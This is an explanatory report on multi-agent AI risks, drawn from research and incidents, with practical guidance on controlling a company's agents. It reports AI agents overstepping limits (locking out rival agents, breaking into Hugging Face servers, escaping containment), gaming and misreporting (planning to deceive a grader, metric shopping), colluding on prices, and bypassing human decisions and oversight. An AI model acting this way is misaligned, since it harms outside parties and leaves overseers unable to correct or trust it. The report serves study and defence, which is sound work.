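- *Unsettled*: the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

About 118 of the 120 runs with Mythos 5 (98%) ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or were never settled, and each model left dozens of conflicts unresolved. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly reached some settlement within two hours.

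The 98% describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and negotiating. Anthropic concludes that the ability to settle a conflict does not simply improve with a model's other abilities, and that a more capable model can use force sooner. On a company's live system, two hours of sabotage could do a lot of damage before the agents reached a settlement.

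The truces usually began when the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. In many of these runs, the agents left written apologies, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene. This response is close to what a manager would want, although it came late.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter without asking a person. They held a tournament to see which language performed best, and the losers handed the program over to the winner. In one case, the Rust agent proposed measures that looked neutral but would probably favour Rust, and its reasoning included a warning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The agents counted as having reached a truce, even though nobody with authority over the program had chosen Rust and the losers gave up what their users had asked for. Stopping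 to ask a person would have left the decision with the principals.

The set-up made conflict likely because the agents had enough access to lock one another out, they had no common superior, and nobody had told them that others were at work. But Anthropic says it designed the experiment after seeing similar behaviour in real deployment. The same conditions could plausibly arise in a large company, where two teams that don't know about each other might both have good reasons to give their agents administrator access to the same system.

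Companies also often give contradictory instructions. Suppose finance tells the purchasing agent to cut freight costs, and production tells the scheduling agent to keep the line running at any price. Two employees with these instructions would probably discover the conflict over the phone and take it to a manager. The agents may learn of it only from changes in the order system. The purchasing agent cancels the express freight, the scheduling agent books it again, and each treats the other's action as an obstacle.

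No one in this example wrote careless instructions or intended a conflict, so checking each agent's instructions separately would not reveal the problem. The company would have to find out which agents can change the same order, tell each of them about the others, and name a person to decide when their instructions conflict.

### When a team beats one agent

If coordination is this difficult, a company should have a good reason to use several agents where one would do. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues, working outside Anthropic, collected over 1,600 records of runs from seven popular frameworks for building agent teams. The frameworks' failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. The researchers read 150 records closely and drew up a list of 14 kinds of failure. People who applied the list separately agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect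 agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Cemri and colleagues traced about 44% of the failures they found to the design of the system, including agents that disobeyed the task's specification. Another 32% arose between agents, for example when one ignored what another had told it or failed to ask for clarification. The remaining 24% were failures to check the work properly. Improving only the agents' communication would therefore leave most of the problems in place. The researchers improved success by 9.4% and 15.6% by redesigning teams, and they argue that better models will not be enough without better design.

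The models in that study are now old, so the failure rates are probably too high for current agents. The teams also shared an orchestrator and a workspace, and *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds further kinds of failure when agents keep private information and work for different principals. Lists of this sort are also limited if they cover only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, as *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) acknowledges of its own catalogue, because they cannot show how often the same faults occur in discussions that reached the right answer.

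High failure rates do not show that a single agent would have done better. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made that comparison directly. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with the same tools, instructions and overall amount of computation for one agent as for a team. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

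- an *independent* team, whose members work alone while a program joins their answers without comparing them;
- a *centralised* team, in which an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results;
- a *decentralised* team, in which all the agents debate until they agree;
- a *hybrid* team, which has an orchestrator but also lets the agents talk to one another.

Using a team lowered performance by 0.3% on average across all the tasks and kinds of team, but the effect varied greatly between tasks, as the results for centralised teams show.

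| Task | One agent succeeds | Centralised team succeeds | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

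The financial tasks divide easily into separate parts. One agent can read the news about a merger while a second searches company filings and a third studies the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combines what they found. Every kind of team outperformed the single agent on these tasks by at least 57%.

The steps in each Minecraft task have to be done in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts the materials in place and crafts the wall. A team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third craft the wall, although looking up the recipe is instant and every agent can see the inventory. The first two agents added messages but no useful work. All four kinds of team did much worse than a single agent, and the independent team did worst, succeeding 17% of the time.

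Agents that share work get in each other's way partly because talking to each other uses up their token budget. Each attempt had about 4,800 tokens on average. A single agent took about seven turns of some 670 tokens each, while a centralised team took about 28 turns of some 170 tokens each. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve showing that the number of turns rises faster than the number of agents. Extended to ten agents, the curve gives about 157 turns of roughly 30 tokens each, which is barely enough for a sentence or two.

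Such a small budget also limits how far the study's results apply to a company with more to spend. Anthropic's flaw-hunting team used 27 million tokens. With a budget that large, each agent can think at length and still have plenty of tokens left for messages, and the company may be willing to pay extra to finish sooner. The study tests whether a team makes better use of the same small budget, not whether adding both agents and money improves the result.

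Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that a team tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of the tasks. The idea is plausible, because a good agent leaves less for a team to improve, while the team's messages still take just as much computation. The evidence for an exact threshold is weaker. The effect becomes uncertain when the analysis accounts for the data coming from only six sets of tasks, and the paper's own results include exceptions. On office tasks, a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, but a decentralised team did slightly better, at 66.4%. On command-line work, a single agent was well below the threshold, but a centralised team did worse. Whether a task splits into separate parts seems to be a better guide than the single agent's success rate.

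The study reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause during a run, not the increase in failed tasks. Failed tasks rose much less, from about 53% with one agent to 63% with an independent team, or 1.2 times as many.

### Hierarchy, forums and better models

An orchestrator can help when separate pieces of work need to be combined or checked. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a single agent overlooked facts already established in 16% to 25% of cases, while a centralised team, which has an orchestrator, did so in about 8%. Hybrid teams add more channels between agents, but this did not help further. Misunderstandings and clashes over tasks accounted for 12.4% of cases in hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% in centralised ones.

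The orchestrator's ability also mattered less than the subagents' ability on the web research tasks, where teams with strong subagents and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with the reverse, for models from all three companies. Across all tasks, centralised teams succeeded 46.3% of the time, decentralised teams 47.7% and single agents 46.6%, so hierarchy brings no general advantage.

In Anthropic's game experiment, naming a chief executive made little difference, but the agents were only told to obey it. An orchestrator would have more effect on how the others behave if it were the only agent that could merge changes or access the live system. None of these experiments tested that, or whether a common superior would have stopped the three agents from fighting over the backend. An orchestrator with authority over all three would at least have seen that their instructions conflicted.

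A forum worked well enough in the search for flaws, where agents used it to review findings and could otherwise work alone. The teams building games also had a forum, but the older models still produced hundreds of changes that nobody merged. The groups in the hidden-profile task talked before voting, but with most models they still voted for the wrong option. A forum lets agents share information and agree on rules, but they still have to use it that way.

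Better models have brought the largest improvements so far, and not only on tasks where agents search separately. Mythos 5 used private facts far better than the other models, and nearly all its conflicts ended in a truce. This weakens the argument that better models cannot solve coordination problems by themselves, at least for these two problems. Good design is still needed, because the Mythos models sometimes used force before they negotiated, and a Mythos 5 group with the decisive facts in front of it still chose wrongly about 15% of the time.

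A single agent given the same facts was almost always right. So when a decision depends on only a few documents, a company can avoid the problem by giving them all to one agent. This doesn't work when the material is too long for one agent to read, or when the facts belong to different companies that won't share them.

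## Can agents that behave well alone behave badly as a group?

Developers mostly test AI agents one at a time, checking whether each one refuses harmful requests and stops when told to. Companies may then run thousands of copies. Testing one copy is enough only if agents that behave well alone also behave well as a group, and many researchers doubt that they do.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents into three kinds. Miscoordination is a failure to work together despite compatible goals. Conflict means working against each other, as the three agents did when each tried to rewrite the same backend. Collusion is cooperation that the agents' principals or society do not want. The paper also lists seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment and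 trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. Emergent agency means that a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has.

### Two agents that would each ask first

An agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them decide. Suppose it thinks an order has a 60% chance of earning the factory $10,000 and a 40% chance of losing as much. Placing the order is worth $2,000 on average, and dropping it is worth nothing. Asking a manager who always decides correctly is worth $6,000 on average, because the manager would stop the order if it were bad. If the manager is wrong half the time, asking is worth only $1,000, and the agent does better by placing the order without asking. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) developed this idea into a model of corrigibility for a single agent.

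*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) adds a second agent. In its example, each agent controls one advertising campaign and a marketing manager oversees both. An agent can launch its campaign without permission, ask the manager, or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the firm gets 40% of what the first would earn alone plus 60% of what the second would. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, in arbitrary units, but is quite unsure of both figures. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses badly.

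The table gives the profit that agent 1 expects, followed by the profit that agent 2 expects.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When the other agent has scrapped its campaign, each agent prefers asking (0.49) to launching (0.48), so each is corrigible on its own. If both ask, agents 1 and 2 expect 0.39 and 0.40. But agent 1 can then get 0.41 by launching, because asking lets the manager run only the other campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 also prefers launching (0.10) to asking (0.03). Both therefore launch without permission, and each expects a worse result than if both had asked. This is the only Nash equilibrium in the table, meaning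 the only outcome where neither agent can do better by changing its choice alone.

This is miscoordination, since the firm's real profit is the same for every agent. An earlier version of the paper has an example closer to conflict, in which two nations' cyber-defence agents detect the same threat. Agrawal and colleagues give each nation a payoff of 6 if both agents wait for approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each agent does best by matching the other's choice, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. A believable promise to wait would be enough to keep both under control.

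Corrigibility carries over to the group when the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, as it might be for campaigns with separate budgets and customers. The other agent's action then adds the same amount to each of an agent's options, so it cannot change which is best. Agrawal and colleagues call this case "knife-edge" because a small departure from it can break the result. In their model, an agent asks the person as long as the gain or loss it expects is no larger than σ²/2β, where σ measures the agent's uncertainty and β how error-prone the person is. With both set to 1, the limit is 0.5. An agent that expects a gain of 0.4 would ask, but if running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, the expected gain rises to 0.55 and the agent launches without asking.

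An agent that expected only 0.2 would still ask, with or without the bonus. The advertising agents also start very close to the limit. By the paper's formula, launching together is no longer an equilibrium if each agent expects no more than 0.3 from its own campaign and a loss of the same size from the other's. The risk is therefore greatest when each agent is confident that it knows better than the others. Agrawal and colleagues say they found the same failure with many other ways of combining the payoffs, and they regard it as the norm.

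The model assumes that agents choose once, at the same time, and without communicating, all of which may differ in practice. It also assumes that an agent can launch a campaign without permission. If a firm prevents its agents from doing so, it does not have to rely on their willingness to ask.

### A consultancy that drops its objectors

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) tested whether teams of agents behave as ethically as their members. Single agents and teams, all running Claude Opus 4.1, worked on the same 12 tasks. Ten were requests to a consultancy, modelled on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. In one, a regional bank wanted higher profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. The other two tasks were software projects in which the cheaper or more popular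 solution harmed people. One of these was a news recommender, where false articles drew more views.

The teams' work was better for business but less ethical. On the consultancy tasks, AI graders scored each proposal from 1 to 7 on how well it followed the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Single agents refused more often, and refusals counted as perfectly ethical, but the gap was still 2.27 points without them. People who rated 74 of the proposals from 0 to 1 without knowing their origin also rated the single agents' work higher, at 0.72 compared with 0.38 for the teams'.

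The transcripts suggest two reasons. Dividing the task meant that agents making financial projections or searching the web never considered whether the whole plan was acceptable, whereas a single agent saw all of it. Some agents did object by email. The others ignored these agents and left them off later emails, so the final proposal came from agents that had no objections. The software teams had reviewers, but they tended to approve work without comparing it with their own. One reviewer accepted a strategy that maximised misinformation although it had written a more balanced one itself.

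Shen and colleagues repeated the tasks with the newer Claude Opus 4.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ethics gap shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 for the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 for a hospital treatment task, but it stayed at 0.142 for the news recommender. They found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models, one of which scored low even when it worked alone. So a better model can close most of the gap on some tasks and none of it on others, and a company would have to test the team to find out which. The researchers chose tasks that set profit against ethics, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary work.

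### Sellers that stop competing

A group can also do harm when every agent carries out its instructions well. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, three to eight agents sold the same product, which each bought for 10. Each had to maximise its own profit.

Competition should push the price down to about 10. If four sellers charge 15 and split 100 customers equally, each earns 125 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 14.99 wins all the customers and earns 499. The others have the same incentive, so the price falls until a further cut would mean selling at a loss. Customers benefit, although no seller set out to help them.

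Repeating the game weakens this pressure. If the others respond to a price cut by dropping to 10, the seller that undercut them earns 499 once and almost nothing afterwards. It would have earned 1,250 over ten rounds by staying at 15. So the sellers gain by keeping prices high if each can trust the others to do the same.

When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Equal prices alone don't prove collusion, because competing sellers would also end up near 10. How far above 10 the prices settled would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic does not report it.

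An auditor who reads the agents' messages could catch them agreeing on a price floor, but not silently matching each other's prices. Training also affects how readily agents collude. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude began forming illegal cartels in a simulated vending business after Anthropic trained it to do business tasks and resist hostile agents. The cartels disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of a later model.

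### Ten checkers with one blind spot

Companies often try to make agents safer by having several check the same work. If ten checkers each miss 1% of errors, and their misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss a given error is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. If their misses come from one shared blind spot, all ten miss the same 1%, so ten checkers catch no more errors than one.

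Even a little overlap in what the checkers miss removes most of the benefit of using several. Suppose only a tenth of each checker's misses come from a shared blind spot. All ten would then fail together about once in 1,000 errors, and adding ninety more checkers would barely change that. Agents built on the same model are especially prone to this kind of correlated failure.

Anthropic found that such agents can make similar choices even when the task is open-ended. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a software project the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group had to build something impressive, over half chose one of two standard programming projects and then ran into similar problems, even though they could talk to one another.

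The agents in these examples made similar choices, which does not show that they make the same errors, and Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because their instructions and histories differ. The agents also came from a single developer. Still, a company that runs a thousand copies of one model should not count them as a thousand separate opinions. Anderson recommends that monitors use a different model from the agents they watch, preferably one from a different family.

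### How 1,200 separate agents became an organisation

The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, is the largest known case of agents forming a group that nobody wanted. It began when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a particular software flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone.

Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of the impossible tasks found that it could leave messages for other agents in an internal service they all used, and asked for ideas. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed what followed. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about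 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed there.

The agents soon divided the work. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent joined with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget, and the founder passed on its notes. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the result as "a sprawling hierarchy". While the successor was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and other agents passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the successor. The agents adopted terms such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid spoiling one another's work, with mixed success. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others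 about 40 seconds to object.

The agents all wanted to get a passing score on tasks they could not solve. Within hours they had worked out what the correct answers must be, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they began large projects to deceive it. OpenAI was not using such a grader, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

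Some agents ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own chances. Others acted as recruiters and looked for agents with little budget left. One agent hesitated, was pressured to "please honor commit", and eventually decided that the benefit to the others outweighed its own loss.

The group turned to Hugging Face because it hoped to find clues about how the test was scored. On 11 July, after one agent had shown that an attack could work, participation among the agents active on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%. About 700 agents took part. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the cheating research, and because they tended to help their "peers". Anderson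 cites an agent whose reasoning for continuing included "peers doing it".

The board clearly made the agents more capable. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would not have reached alone. Whether the board also made them less ethical is less clear. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the board's members were not representative of all the agents. Separating the board's influence from this selection effect would require running the same agents with and without the board. But Anderson knows of no agent that tried to report or stop the group, which is a bad sign for anyone who hopes that agents will keep one another in check.

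The investigators had six days to analyse an enormous amount of text, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that the analysis may contain errors and may exaggerate how well coordinated the group was. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the claims about motive.

### Missed alerts and missing safeguards

OpenAI had run the test without several protections that its customers get. It had switched off the filters that block hacking, as Anthropic had in its security tests. The agents also lacked the standard instructions to stay within bounds and the second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of some models, but mainly those its staff used for coding.

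People still had several chances to notice. An internal team saw agents using a message board around 26 May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a similar board in an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. In early July, agent activity brought down the shared service, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw they had used, replaced the service and restarted the tests on 7 July. At the time, the leaders responsible for incidents did not know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

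OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from peers that drew agents away from their goal. Its training contributed to the last two. OpenAI trains models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes they carried the habit over to unapproved channels. In one training run behind the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases such as sharing data rose sharply.

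OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the standard instructions and software it gives customers can cut attacks on outside systems during the test more than a hundredfold. Both findings come from tests it designed after it knew what to look for. The June alert is another reason for caution, because monitoring worked but people let the run continue.

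### Contact between test runs in Britain

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents had taken unauthorized actions during its hacking tests. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by a security think tank, counts 17 of them, 15 by a Claude Mythos 5 agent and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Security Institute had allowed internet access, and the developers' filters against hacking were off.

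In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of harm. Anderson adds that Mythos 5 agents in separate runs coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created.

The incident is weaker evidence about groups than the one at OpenAI, because one agent could have done the worst part alone. But it does show that models from a second developer can contact each other across runs that were supposed to be separate.

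### Catastrophe without a hidden goal

Anderson argues that a large group of AI agents could turn dangerous suddenly, even if none of them had a harmful goal the day before. In many other accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, a system secretly holds a goal of its own throughout its work and waits for a chance to act on it. A developer can look for such a goal and feel somewhat reassured if they find none, but on Anderson's view that reassurance may be misplaced.

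A situation that leads one agent to misbehave will probably have the same effect on other copies of the model, so their failures are likely to be correlated. Misbehaviour could spread through messages, as it seems to have done on the board. It could also arise in many agents at once from something they all encounter in a shared place, such as an AI company's codebase. A group that forms in either way can do more than its members could alone. If the agents already have access to important systems, they might cause great damage before anyone understands what is happening.

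The OpenAI incident supports most of these steps on a small scale. The agents wanted a passing score on a test, and IST likewise thinks the agents in all the incidents it reviewed were focused on their task, not a broader goal. The OpenAI agents still went from asking for help to breaking into another company in under three days. But the incident offers no evidence for the last step. The agents damaged no critical system, and the attack faded after most of them stopped running on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them. Anderson also cites research by Papadopoulos and colleagues which found that bad behaviour spreading between agents is currently easy to prevent, though he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate.

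Anderson makes a further claim, that groups of this kind will tend towards more ambitious aims. He gives three reasons:

- *Formation.* An agent with an ambitious goal needs more help, so it is more likely to recruit others.
- *Drift.* If agents in a group sometimes pick up new goals, the ambitious ones give them more reason to seek influence, and so spread further.
- *Selection.* When people shut groups down, the most persistent and best hidden survive.

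He calls the evidence mixed, and the incident counts against drift in particular. The group kept to its aim of passing the test, and the main coordinator seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once it found no link to the test's targets. Selection has some support, since agents set up a new board after OpenAI unknowingly erased an earlier one. But that shows persistence rather than ambition, and the model may have learned the habit in training. The wider argument does not depend on drift, because the agents did serious harm while pursuing a modest goal.

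The test conditions are a stronger reason for doubt. Few companies will ask thousands of agents to hack software, give many of them impossible tasks and budgets that last for days, and remove the usual safeguards. A hundredfold reduction in attacks, if it holds in real use, would make such a group much less likely to form. But the risk may not fall in proportion, because a group needs only one agent to make each discovery. One agent set up the board, and one found the login details that the others started from at Hugging Face.

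Agents had also begun leaving each other messages in more ordinary circumstances. In May, OpenAI was training agents on everyday tasks, some of which needed files that the agents could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks, but almost any office task can become impossible if someone forgets to share a file. One agent that was missing a file of protein data left a note asking any agent that had it to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, and before the end of the month agents were using information from this first message board to get onto the internet without permission.

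## How can an organisation limit, watch and stop its own agents?

Most organisations that use agents did not build the underlying models and cannot retrain them, but they can decide what an agent can access, who watches it and how to stop it. These decisions matter even in routine work, because if someone forgets to share a file with an agent, it may look for a way around the problem.

Suppose a company's software pays any invoice that exactly matches an order and a delivery. About 100 invoices a day don't match, perhaps because one invoice covers two orders or a supplier has changed its name. The accounts staff spend about four minutes on each, or 6 hours and 40 minutes a day, and the company would like an agent to handle and pay these invoices instead.

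### Seven practices from 2023

The white paper in which Shavit and colleagues described degrees of agency also contains an early list of seven practices that such a company should follow, each with open questions. They warned that the practices would not fully remove the risks of even 2023's AI systems.

Experiments and accidents have since tested most of them. The seventh, the ability to interrupt an agent, failed in an incident on 20 September 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's research models got out of a restricted training environment and that the automatic shutdown did not work.

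| Practice | What it asks for | Evidence since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability | Test whether the agent can do the task reliably | Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as the break-ins |
| Limits and approval | Rule out some actions and have a person authorise others | Testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands |
| Default behaviour | Have the agent prefer the least disruptive action and ask when unsure | Claude Code asks more often on complex tasks, but the PocketOS agent deleted a database without asking |
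| Legibility | Let people see the agent's actions and reasoning | No agent on METR's list erased its logs, but a model's written reasoning misled a monitor |
| Automatic monitoring | Have a second AI system check the first | A model blocked 89% of the commands that the testers were shown |
| Attribution | Make an agent traceable to the person behind it | Little direct testing |
| Interruption | Let the user stop the agent at any time | The automatic stop failed in September 2026 |

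Attribution matters most when an agent deals with outsiders, who need a reliable way to identify it. The company can apply the other six practices to its invoice agent without outside help.

### Before the agent starts

An organisation first has to decide whether the task suits an agent. Shavit and colleagues suggest testing each part of the task separately. One early GPT-4 customer built an agent to troubleshoot Amazon's cloud service, and wrote separate tests for gathering information, calculating and reasoning.

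For the invoice agent, the parts might be reading the amount, finding the order and choosing the bank account. If it gets these right 99.5%, 99% and 99.9% of the time, and the errors are independent, it handles about 98.4% of invoices correctly, so one or two of each day's 100 go wrong. The accounts staff can correct an invoice booked to the wrong order, but they may never recover a payment sent to the wrong account. The task suits an agent if people will notice most of its mistakes in time to correct them.

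Testing the parts separately doesn't show what the agent will do when it can't finish its task. After the break-ins, Anthropic added to its pre-release tests a security exercise that can't be solved within the rules. The company with the invoice agent could similarly include invoices that nobody ought to pay, such as one for goods that never arrived. The agent should set these aside, and it would be worrying if it matched one to an old order that roughly fits.

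The company then enters the agent in an inventory. A useful entry lists the agent's task, its model and version, the systems it can change, the subagents it can start, the people who can stop it and the one employee who owns it. If the owner leaves, the agent stops until someone else takes over. The inventory would show whether a second agent can edit the same orders.

Security measures based on an inventory cover only what the inventory lists. In spring 2026, Anthropic worked hard to secure the agents used inside the company. It later acknowledged that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and the July incidents happened in that kind of setting.

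### Credentials, scope and limits

The agent needs its own login. If it uses an employee's, nobody can tell from the log which of them did what, and the company can't block one without blocking the other. Least privilege means giving that login only the access the agent's current task requires. The invoice agent needs to read invoices, orders and delivery records, and write payment proposals. It doesn't need access to the payroll or permission to delete anything.

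Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent could get around an access limit by emailing someone and persuading them to take the action it isn't allowed to take. If the invoice agent can't change a supplier's bank details, it might ask an employee who can. Staff therefore need to know that a request from the agent carries no authority of its own.

Written instructions further limit what an agent may do within those permissions. Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a claim turns out to be false, as it did in July, the agent has to guess the rule. So the company should write "do not pay an invoice without an order" rather than "every invoice has an order".

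Anthropic also asks its partners to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task often look for other ways to do it. An office can't guarantee that every invoice is payable, but its instructions can give the agent an acceptable way to fail, such as "If you can't find the order, put the invoice in the exceptions folder and go on to the next one."

Instructions can fail, so the company also needs limits that software enforces. Suppose the agent may spend $2,000 per invoice and $40,000 a day. It can waste about $40,000 before anyone notices if someone reads the log every morning, or $200,000 if someone reads it only on Fridays. More frequent reviews can therefore reduce the possible loss as effectively as a lower cap. The limit per invoice would not be enough alone, because an agent might split a large payment, as the delivery agent did with its freight.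 Shavit and colleagues suggest also limiting how long an agent runs unattended, by having it stop at intervals until a person has reviewed its work and authorised it to continue.

The most valuable limit is probably to let the agent propose payments but not make them. A simple program without a language model holds the bank login, and it pays only if the account number matches the company's supplier file, the invoice is unpaid and the amount is within the limits. The agent can't edit the supplier file, so if it misreads an invoice or a fraudster fools it, it can still cause an overpayment to a genuine supplier, but it can't send money to a stranger. When a supplier changes its bank account, an employee phones to confirm.

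### While the agent runs

A log records each proposal, the documents the agent opened and what the payment program did. The agent must not be able to edit the log. Shavit and colleagues consider logging a lighter check than approval, since people can keep track of many more actions without slowing the agent down. They add that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. For example, the agent can match an invoice to an order and a person can review the match the next morning, but a person should approve the first payment to a new account before it is sent.

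Few people would read 100 routine entries carefully every day, so software has to raise alerts. It might flag two equal payments to one supplier in a week, or an agent that keeps trying an action the payment program has blocked. Alerts and logs can expose private data, including suppliers' bank details, so the company has to limit who can read them.

An alert helps only if the person who receives it stops the agent. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert but let the agent carry on. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a stricter rule the company adopted afterwards. If OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

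This rule makes stopping the default when nobody is sure, and a company can copy it without OpenAI's technology. The company needs someone on duty who may halt the agent without asking permission and who won't be blamed for a false alarm. A needless one-hour halt would delay about a dozen invoices, which is a minor harm compared with a run of bad payments.

A company that rents its model should also find out what the supplier can stop. OpenAI's developer documentation describes three levels of protection, depending on how an agent connects to the model. OpenAI's monitoring can block a misbehaving agent on some connections but can only send an alert on others. It does not cover requests through the Chat Completions interface, although other safety checks apply. A blocked request returns an error, so the company's software must recognise that error as an order to stop and not retry the request.

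### Why stopping takes more than a button

Suppose the agent proposes several payments that make no sense, and the head of accounts decides to stop it. Closing the main program would leave several tasks unfinished or still running.

When the agent stops, some payments will be partway through. The company can discard proposals still waiting. The bank may be able to recall a payment it has not completed, but after that the company has to ask the recipient to return the money. If the agent stops after a payment goes out but before anyone records it, the invoice still looks unpaid, and an employee may pay it again. Engineers prevent this by giving each payment a reference number and having the payment program reject any number it has already used.

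Subagents can keep working after the orchestrator stops, so Shavit and colleagues want the user to be able to stop every subagent too. An always-on agent that is triggered by invoices may also start again when the next one arrives, unless someone turns off the trigger.

Other people and services may depend on the agent. The finance department's cash forecast may use its entries, and suppliers may hold back deliveries if the agent stops and they go unpaid. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a loan-approval chatbot that normally fails 1% of the time, and a few employees handle those cases. If every copy fails at once, the employees can't cope and lending stops. The invoice company would face the same problem if it had moved its accounts staff to other work, because halting the agent would leave people with nearly seven hours of extra work a day.

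Finally, stopping the agent can't recall an email that has already given one supplier's prices to another.

A sensible procedure therefore starts by withdrawing the agent's power to act. The head of accounts suspends the payment program and the agent's login, turns off the triggers, stops the subagents and then stops the orchestrator. Someone then compares the company's records with the bank's to find missing or duplicated payments. Shavit and colleagues similarly distinguish halting one kind of action, for instance by revoking financial credentials, from shutting down the whole agent. They also note that in a life-threatening emergency, shutting down even a faulty agent could do more harm than leaving it on.

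They recommend that the agent prepare for interruption. An agent inviting five people to a meeting may be interrupted after two invitations, so it could first set up a message telling anyone already invited that the meeting might not happen. The invoice agent could keep a list of unfinished payments. Such preparation becomes harder as the work gets more complex, and cleaning up might require another agent.

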